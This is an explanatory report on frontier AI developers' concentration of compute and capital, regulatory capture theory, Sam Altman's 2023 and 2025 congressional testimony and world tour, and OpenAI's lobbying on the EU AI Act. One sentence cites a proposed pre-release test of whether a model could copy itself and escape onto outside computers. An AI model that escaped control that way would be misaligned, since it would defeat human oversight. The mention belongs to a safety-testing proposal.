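# The power of a few AI developers and their leaders' influence on policy

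## What power frontier AI developers hold and how companies influence policy

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few because most organisations cannot gather enough chips, money and specialist staff. Their leaders are in constant contact with governments. They testify before legislatures, advise ministers, pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns and negotiate contracts with the same states that might regulate them. This contact has grown since 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off the current AI boom. People disagree about how much it changes what governments do and whether it benefits anyone besides the companies.

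### The companies and their leaders

Five American developers had the most computing power going into 2026. The estimates below, for December 2025, come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. They are given in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the combined peak speed of a company's various AI chips.

| Developer | Leader | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
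|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, within Sundar Pichai's Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, as head of Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, as head of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

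The table ranks resources, not model quality. It also leaves out China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes China's leading laboratories as globally competitive despite their smaller resources.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone 10 to 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models or systems unrelated to language. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone owns roughly a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from companies like these,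 but their share of use may grow. If the two began with a fifth of the world's computing power and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this calculation a naive illustration and doubts that chip production could keep up with such growth for long.

Capital has also become concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, compared with about $1.95 trillion for SpaceX (which also builds rockets), according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the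 finance writer Igor Pejic (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

Pejic argues that AI developers can often turn cash directly into better models, so access to capital keeps rivals out. The Chinese laboratories are a reason to think this is not strictly true.

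### Power over the technology, the market and policy

These numbers describe size. Power is a looser word, and it helps to separate three things that it can mean here.

A frontier developer has power over the technology itself because it chooses what to train, what to release and to whom, and what its models will refuse to do. Where no law applies, its decision is final. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, object that AI decisions rest with "a handful of individuals responsible primarily to themselves and their shareholders". They worry about concentration of power, in which a few people make decisions that affect many others, who have little ability to refuse or correct those decisions or replace the people who make them.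 Their first remedy is accountability, which requires decision-makers to explain their decisions to someone who can overrule, punish or remove them.

Even shareholders may not be able to do that. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Members of the public who buy the stock split the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they own. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board and has no financial claim on the company through its share. Investors therefore have almost no say despite supplying the money, and the founders do not choose most of the board. Whether this amounts to accountability depends on how willing the trustees are to use their votes against management.

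Market power is the ability to set terms for customers and competitors. The AI industry is concentrated. Pejic, citing Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to language models through programming interfaces. OpenAI still leads among consumers. But these positions change quickly, and no firm's looks secure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025, far behind OpenAI's, and by the summer of 2026 it was well ahead.

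The competitors also do a lot of business with one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Companies that compete for customers can therefore want the same thing from a government.

Power over public policy works differently from both, because a company cannot pass a law. It has to go through officials who are free to say no. A developer may lead the market and still lose in parliament, and a developer with few customers may have a minister's ear. (Some researchers fear something much worse, that a few people could use AI to seize power outright. Influence over rules is a more ordinary matter, and it needs its own evidence.)

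### Where a leader's influence comes from

Much of the companies' influence comes from knowing things that officials do not. This information asymmetry makes regulators depend on the companies they regulate for facts. Epoch AI had to infer most of the entries in the table above from electricity capacity, spending and press reports, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Its upper estimate for Google DeepMind is two and a half times the lower one. If outside specialists cannot say how many chips a company uses, a legislative aide will have even more trouble judging what an unreleased model can do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, points out that agencies without the expertise to regulate a new technology turn for guidance to experts in the industry they are supposed to regulate. The advice may be honest and correct, but the agency has little to check it against.

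A developer may also control something a government wants. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, around 3 percent of the American economy by Epoch AI's estimate. A government that hopes for a share of that construction, or for the best models in its ministries and armed forces, has a reason to keep the developer happy, even if the company never asks for anything.

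Money is the most visible way companies influence policy. Lobbying means trying to persuade officials or legislators directly, and both the United States and the European Union require companies to disclose part of their lobbying, so researchers can study the disclosed totals. A single person can also spend heavily on election campaigns. ABC News reported that Musk spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections and later said he regretted it. Companies fund research institutes too. Google, Amazon and Meta all give unrestricted donations to Brookings, which disclosed this beneath Wheeler and Baer's attack on "Big AI". The donations evidently did not prevent that criticism, but one published article cannot show whether they discouraged others.

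Fame also affects policy, though researchers have measured its influence less. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that scientists who are popular on social media can persuade policymakers simply by being visible to them, and that this may be a new form of regulatory capture. The paper says the mechanism still needs study. A well-known chief executive has the same advantage and also has a company's resources.

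People also move between companies and government. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss describe an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. Such a move can be a reward for past favours, but it can also happen because few people understand the subject and both sides want to hire them. Anthropic has looser ties to government through its trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a former adviser to Senator John McCain. Neither regulated AI, but both know how Washington works and have contacts there.

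Companies can use all of these to win a vote on a particular clause, or to set the agenda by influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all. *Brainrot* (2026) describes AI policy as triage, in which someone has to decide which harms to address first, and argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have shaped the current priorities. It suggests that addiction and the loss of human skills are neglected risks. The generative AI industry, think tanks, charities and universities all try to influence policy priorities. Successful agenda-setting is hard to detect afterwards because it leaves no amendment or recorded vote.

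### From influence to capture

Influence on policy is normal in a democracy, and a regulator who never spoke to the industry would probably write bad rules. Critics usually allege something more serious, regulatory capture, which is a lasting shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry.

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Economists had commonly explained regulation as a way to protect the public from market failures. Stigler proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no private firm can do,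 and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, and fix prices.

Stigler thought that control over entry was usually worth more to firms than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it, while a licence requirement keeps them out. His best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The public tolerates these restrictions because each voter loses only a little and cannot easily vote on a single issue, whereas the firms gain a lot and organise.

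He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where railways ran longer hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits the idea that farmers and railways pressed their interests. But the link with road quality fits ordinary highway maintenance equally well, and Stigler had included that factor because the public would care about damage to the roads.

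Stigler's theory gives a reason to be suspicious when AI companies ask for regulation, because an established developer may easily afford an expensive licence or test that would keep a start-up out of the market. But the theory doesn't prove that any particular request is self-serving. Fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, an assessment in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gave its most famous line as the example.

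Carpenter and Moss object to the method. Stigler held that one should deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gained. But every regulation moves income from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry can benefit through coincidence or an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to serve the industry too. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, capture requires that the industry itself, knowingly and by its own action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. A person who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

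- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this definition, a company can get what it asked for without having captured anything. The standard is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss doubt anyone has fully met it even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case. They accept that they will miss some real instances of capture because they think false diagnoses are much more common. That judgement seems harder to defend for AI, where so much of the relevant evidence is confined to companies and private meetings.

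Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if industry has reduced a regulation's benefit but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or entirely replaced. Besides capture that shuts out competitors, Carpenter and Moss recognise a "corrosive" kind, in which industry weakens the rules. The same tests therefore apply to a developer that lobbies for a lighter law and to one that lobbies for a licensing requirement.

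The distinction between weak and strong capture matters to the AI debate because several writers treat the danger of capture as a reason not to regulate. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave AI to general law on fraud, injury and contract. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator on related grounds. It says that capture need not involve corruption, and that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and health care, would also press the regulator. Carpenter and Moss warn against treating the risk of capture as a case against regulation. If most capture is weak, as they suspect, the better response will often be to repair the regulator.

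### Testing a claim of influence

An invented example shows how much the details matter. A country's digital ministry introduces a licence for every AI model trained above a certain scale, and the required tests cost €20 million. Arden, the country's largest developer, had publicly asked for such a licence and already runs the tests for its own purposes. Two start-ups give up. If the policy is judged by who gained from it, Arden has secured a barrier against competitors.

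Now suppose that the ministry had circulated its draft eight months before it first met Arden, after criminals used a model to break into a hospital's network. Arden would then have asked for something the ministry had already proposed. Or suppose that the draft had exempted small firms, and that the exemption was removed over the written objections of the ministry's engineers, a week after Arden's lawyers sent in their own text. The public record would look almost the same in both cases, with a request followed by a law. Only the removal of the exemption is evidence of capture, and even then a critic would have to argue that the exemption was good for the public.

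Four questions bring out the difference.

1. **What did the leader or company want?** The answer should be as specific as the evidence allows. "Regulation" is too vague, since Arden could want a licence and oppose an exemption within it.
2. **What means did they use?** Testimony, private meetings, draft text, donations, a threat to leave the country and the offer of a contract all leave different traces.
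3. **What policy changed?** A speech or a friendly photograph is not a policy. A clause, a budget or a contract is.
4. **What else could explain the change?** Candidates include public opinion, an accident, a rival lobby, pressure from another country, and what officials already believed.

Searching for other explanations is the hardest part, chiefly because companies often ask for what officials already favour. Competent lobbyists find out what the ministry is inclined to do and ask for a version of it, and they spend most of their time with legislators who already half agree. Requests and outcomes will then match even if the lobbying achieved nothing. This apparent agreement can also hide influence. An official may favour a measure because of a briefing from the company two years earlier, or may quietly drop an idea because they expect a large employer to fight it.

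Some evidence of influence is stronger than a match between what a company requested and what a policy says. Dated drafts show what officials intended before the company got involved. Agreement on specific wording is stronger evidence than agreement on general direction, because many people may want "safety testing" but very few will independently choose the same threshold and the same exemption. An official giving up a position they had defended in public is also some evidence, provided that no accident, election or court ruling came in between.

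## Sam Altman's Senate testimony and world tour, 2023

In the first half of 2023, Sam Altman visited several governments to ask for rules on the technology his company sold. He made much of his case publicly, in sworn testimony and signed articles, so outsiders can compare his requests with what governments later did. His campaign is evidence that companies do not lobby only for lighter rules.

### Washington, January to May

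By early June Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He started in January, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, at an off-the-record breakfast that the Aspen Institute, a think tank, organised for members of Congress. He answered questions and previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March. That month he met Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, at OpenAI's offices and told him that AI could shrink the working week from five days to one. OpenAI's head of public policy, Anna Makanju, had a team of only five, so the campaign relied heavily on Altman's time.

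On 4 May Altman went to the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They met Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials, and President Biden dropped by. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists requests only from the government. Officials wanted more transparency, better ways to evaluate AI systems and stronger protection against attackers, and they referred the companies to an existing government risk management framework. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, told The New York Times that the two companies had coordinated their messages before the meeting. On the same trip Altman talked about regulation and China with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

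Altman returned to Washington for two days in mid-May. On the first evening, Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Republican who became Speaker of the House that October, hosted a dinner for 60 House members. Altman showed them ChatGPT for two and a half hours, at one point asking it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu. He testified to the Senate the next morning. He then briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee and later had dinner with Senator Mark Warner and more than a dozen other senators.

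Legislators liked Altman. In earlier years, Congress had to threaten subpoenas to get the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google to appear. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate hearing, found Altman's eagerness "refreshing". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, agreed that Altman seemed different but didn't want to praise OpenAI too much yet.

### What he asked for

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a certain level of capability. He was more definite at the hearing on 16 May, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms. According to the *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke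 their licences. The agency would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results so that nobody had to trust the company or the agency alone.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was by the amount of computing power that went into them. He said he would prefer to decide by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cope with such a vast technology, Altman said he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks. He did not mean it for the models available then, so by his account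 it would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling.

Altman wanted light regulation for start-ups, academic researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use and modify). They would still have to follow some rules, but he told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google". When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the most capable models, Altman saw danger but also benefits, because the authorities would have fewer developers to watch.

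The international part of the plan came six days later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Superintelligence meant future systems far more capable than even AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, demand audits and restrict how a company deployed its system. The paper also suggested a global limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

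Altman opposed anything that would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them. The article also argued that individual countries, not the international body, should decide what an AI may say. Altman avoided firm commitments on some questions. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent, he said that creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not make the promise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at the hearing, and Christina Montgomery of IBM both wanted companies to disclose their training data, but Altman did not mention this in his answer to Kennedy.

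Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing authorities, so Altman was not speaking for the whole industry. Marcus supported an agency but warned that regulatory capture could keep small companies out. Earlier in the hearing, Kennedy had asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that if a new agency lacked its own scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

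### Twenty-five cities

Altman then took the proposal abroad. According to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), his team visited 25 cities in 22 countries on six continents over four weeks in May and June. The stops included Rio de Janeiro and Lagos. Quartz reported that the European leg started in Lisbon, at the private Bilderberg Meeting, and included Spain, France, Poland, Germany and Britain. In the second week of June he visited Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea, and he was in Tokyo on 12 June.

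Press and government reports document meetings with these leaders:

- Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, on 24 May;
- Emmanuel Macron, the French president;
- the leaders of Spain, Poland and Germany;
- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, on 1 June;
- Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president, in the second week of June.

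Quartz reported that Altman met Modi and Yoon, and *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023) reported that he met the Spanish, Polish and German leaders. These reports establish little beyond the fact that the meetings took place. Von der Leyen wrote afterwards that AI could improve lives, but that companies had to "play their part" in managing the risks. Altman called his week in Europe very productive.

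The London meeting is the best documented. Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and they issued a joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures and international cooperation. The statement contains nothing about licences. The three companies agreed to work with the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which already had £100 million.

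Earlier that day Altman had filled a 985-seat auditorium at University College London. Admirers surrounded him afterwards for selfies, and an OpenAI spokesperson said his reception had been much the same throughout the trip (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*). Outside, half a dozen protesters called on OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI. On stage, Altman said he wanted an approach between America's hands-off tradition and Europe's readiness to regulate, with global rules if anyone built a superintelligence.

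### The threat to leave Europe

Europe was much closer than the United States to passing an AI law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. After ChatGPT became popular, members of the European Parliament added duties for developers of large models. Under their draft, developers would have to prevent their models from generating illegal content and publish information about the copyrighted material they trained on. OpenAI had already sent EU officials a white paper on the law in 2022.

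In London on 24 May, Altman told reporters that the current draft of the EU AI Act amounted to over-regulation. "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating," he said, according to Quartz. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, responded that she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

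Altman very likely expected some people to hear his original statement as a threat, since he made it to journalists while criticising the draft law, a few weeks before Parliament was due to vote. It can also be read as a plain fact, because a company that cannot obey a law has to stop doing business under it. Parliament had conceded nothing by the time he withdrew the statement, so he more likely did so because of the backlash than because of any concession.

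Altman's positions in Washington and London were compatible because he wanted strict rules for powerful future models and light ones for models already on sale. The AI Act would have applied to GPT-4, while the proposed American licence would not have. This combination would also have cost OpenAI the least, at least in the short run. Quartz went further and argued that a company asks for regulation only when it knows regulation is coming and hopes to shape it. That fits Europe well enough but not Washington, where Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress.

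### Listening, lobbying and distraction

OpenAI presented the tour as a chance to hear what each community wanted from AI. In its account of the trip, the company mentioned Nigerian school pupils using ChatGPT to study and civil servants in Singapore using it at work, and listed product changes it planned as a result, including better performance in languages other than English. In late May, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow.

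Altman described the trip differently in Tokyo, where he told students that one reason for it was to talk to leaders "about what we think needs to happen globally". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is ‘Optimistic’ He Can Get the AI Laws He Wants* quoted the remark as evidence of a lobbying campaign, and it is hard to call the trip anything else. OpenAI's own account also leaves out the argument over the AI Act. According to that account, policymakers wanted continuing dialogue with the leading developers and safety commitments from them, which is close to what OpenAI was already offering. The company probably did listen to its users, but it was also promoting a proposal to governments.

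Some critics thought the proposal was a diversion. Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University, argued that Altman's story distracted from the concentrated wealth and corporate power that systems like OpenAI's depend on, and that he wanted to use regulation to preserve that power. Gemma Galdón-Clavell, whose firm looks for flaws in algorithms, said at a meeting of American and European officials that talk of science-fiction threats took time away from harms people already understood. Gizmodo complained that the superintelligence article gave present-day problems only one sentence. The article discussed them again later, in a passage that supports the critics more strongly. Altman and his co-authors wrote there that the risks of existing systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely ways of dealing with them seemed appropriate.

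The charge fits that article better than it fits the Senate hearing, where senators spent much of their time on election misinformation, copyright, jobs, local news and children's safety. The tour also didn't stop regulators from using legal powers they already had. Japan's privacy commission issued guidance in early June telling OpenAI to limit the sensitive personal data its models learned from, and Italy's data protection authority had set the company a deadline in May. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in Parliament, told Newman and colleagues that catastrophic risks deserved attention but could not be a reason to leave existing AI unregulated. If Altman's warnings diverted anyone, they more likely did so in countries that were not considering a bill.

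Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, had a different objection, that licensing and testing could favour established companies such as OpenAI. She said Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder". Stigler had raised the same suspicion about licences long before, and the exemption for small developers only partly answers it. A start-up could work without a licence only until its models were good enough to compete with OpenAI's best. Still, small companies would have fared far worse without the exemption, and someone who only wanted to keep rivals out had little reason to offer it.

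There is also decent evidence that Altman meant what he said. In a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI had anything to sell, he called for governments to regulate the most powerful AI. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and presumably counted himself among the good guys. On 30 May 2023 he joined about 350 experts in signing a one-sentence public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, neither of whom worked for a frontier developer at the time.

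Still, many of these people endorsed the warning but not Altman's remedy. Marcus supported an agency, but he wanted a safety review before a company offered any AI product to a hundred million people, which would have covered products like ChatGPT. The protesters in London shared the fear of extinction and wanted developers to stop building anything more powerful than GPT-4. Independent scientists' agreement therefore makes it more likely that Altman was sincere about the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that he proposed the right threshold.

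### What governments did afterwards

Britain is the most plausible case of the tour influencing policy. On 7 June, two weeks after the London meeting, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. On 12 June he said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give the government access to their models for research and safety purposes. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

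The access agreement is fairly clearly linked to the meeting, since it involved the same three companies and the joint statement of 24 May had already mentioned voluntary measures and work with the taskforce. The link to the summit is looser. The same statement described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion and cited an agreement on AI safety among the G7 countries, so Sunak had the ambition to lead that discussion by the time the meeting ended, and quite possibly before it began. Hassabis and Amodei also attended the meeting. Sunak met Google's Sundar Pichai two days later, as the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records, and the scientists' warning followed within the week. The companies together may well have made the summit more likely, but there is no good way to isolate Altman's influence.

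Altman had less success with his larger requests. The tour produced no international agency with the power to inspect AI developers. Still, Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* reported that he told his audience in Tokyo the tour had left him "quite optimistic" about global coordination.

In the United States, the licensing proposal got as far as a framework for an AI law, which Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023. It included licensing by an independent oversight body. The framework reflected the hearing, but not all of its ideas came from Altman. Welch had introduced a bill for a new digital regulator the year before. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham brought up the licensing of nuclear power plants and asked whether AI tools should have licences too, and Altman agreed. The framework also named GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover,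 which went beyond what Altman had told Hirono he wanted.

Congress did not pass a licensing requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold resembled the one Altman had called the easiest option, though others were also proposing computing thresholds. Reporting test results is a much lighter duty than obtaining a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

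Governments mostly adopted the voluntary parts of the programme, and they did not adopt the parts that could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

### "Disastrous": the hearing of May 2025

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). He was nervous about governments setting standards too early, and preferred that they adopt standards after the industry had worked out what these should be. Another senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, said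 yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

Cruz's question was loaded, and a person could favour licences for a few extreme systems while rejecting a heavy-handed European process, but Altman didn't draw that distinction. Two years earlier, the first item on his list had been an agency that tests models and can refuse them licences, which is a form of prior approval. When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, some policy was good. But he added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had learned more about how the world works.

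That may be the whole explanation, but OpenAI's plans and the politics of regulation had also changed. OpenAI was now part of a $500 billion plan to build data centres, and Altman had come to ask for electricity, chips, quicker permits and legal clarity about training. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic turn in Congress towards little or no regulation. Schatz, a Democrat, told the witnesses that not even his side was proposing European-style approval, whereas in 2023 Graham, a Republican, had practically demanded a licence. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

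On the American evidence, politicians' views seem to have influenced Altman at least as much as he influenced theirs. He supported licences in front of senators who liked them and rejected prior approval in front of senators who didn't. This evidence doesn't show whether he would have fought for a licensing bill in 2023 if one had come close to passing.

In September 2026, after the government had reviewed a new OpenAI model under a voluntary scheme, Altman said that he had expected Congress to act after his first testimony. He blamed its failure to act on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do big things, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Between that testimony and these remarks, he had also called prior approval disastrous before Congress.

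## Company lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

OpenAI began lobbying on the EU's AI Act almost a year before Altman told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe. Its requests are recorded in documents that EU institutions had to release, and the successive drafts of the law are also public.

### A high-risk model or a high-risk use?

In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or assessing students, and required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other systems got no new duties. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to a February 2020 policy paper and concludes that the proposal was already behind the latest AI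 when the Commission published it.

The scheme had no obvious place for language models, which people can use for almost anything. Suppose a developer trains a language model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. The Act calls the developer and the software firm providers and the employer a deployer. Even OpenAI agreed that the ranking tool should count as high risk, but there was a dispute over whether the underlying model should too. If the model is high risk, its developer has to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight before anyone has put the model to a particular use. If only the use is high risk, the software firm has those duties, and the employer has to operate the tool properly.

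Developers cannot foresee every product that customers will build with their models. American officials made this point in *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an unofficial negotiating document, and argued that full risk-management duties for all such developers would be "in some cases impossible" to meet. But a software firm that builds on a developer's model has a similar problem, because it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so any flaw in the model passes into its product. The two members who led the European Parliament's work on the law, one of them Brando Benifei, took a middle position in their draft report of April 2022. They opposed excluding general-purpose AI in advance, but would have let providers who could not meet a duty alone share it with their customers by agreement.

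National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council. Every six months, a different country takes over the Council's presidency and the drafting. Slovenia's presidency added an article on "general purpose AI systems", according to *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. France's presidency deleted that article in May 2022. Its replacement, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), would have made general-purpose systems meet "proportionate and tailored requirements" before they went on sale.

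### OpenAI's white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through freedom-of-information requests. The employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. A Commission official told Perrigo that the employees "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper describing the regulation it wanted. The company said policymakers had asked for the paper.

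OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could use it in high-risk ways. GPT-3 was the language model that preceded ChatGPT. The company described how it vetted customers and prohibited certain uses, and proposed changes to the Act's text. The table compares its requests with the drafts at the time and with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request | Draft text in 2022 | Adopted text | Match? |
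|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that rule out high-risk uses, check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | Ruling out high-risk uses earned an exemption, but not if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused" | No such exemption. High risk depends on intended use, and model developers have separate duties | In aim, not in wording |
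| Delete the high-risk clause on generated content and rely on labelling | High risk: AI text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic", and deepfakes | No such clause. Labelling duties remain | Yes |
| Require no new assessment after safety updates | New assessment after every "substantial modification" | Same rule, with an exception for pre-planned changes to systems that keep learning | No |
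| Limit the education and employment categories to uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities | High risk: recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies", and assessing students | Both categories remain, but a system can escape them by "not materially influencing" decisions | Largely |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | The Czech presidency had already proposed this in July 2022 | The Commission may remove uses under set conditions | Yes, but it was already in the draft |

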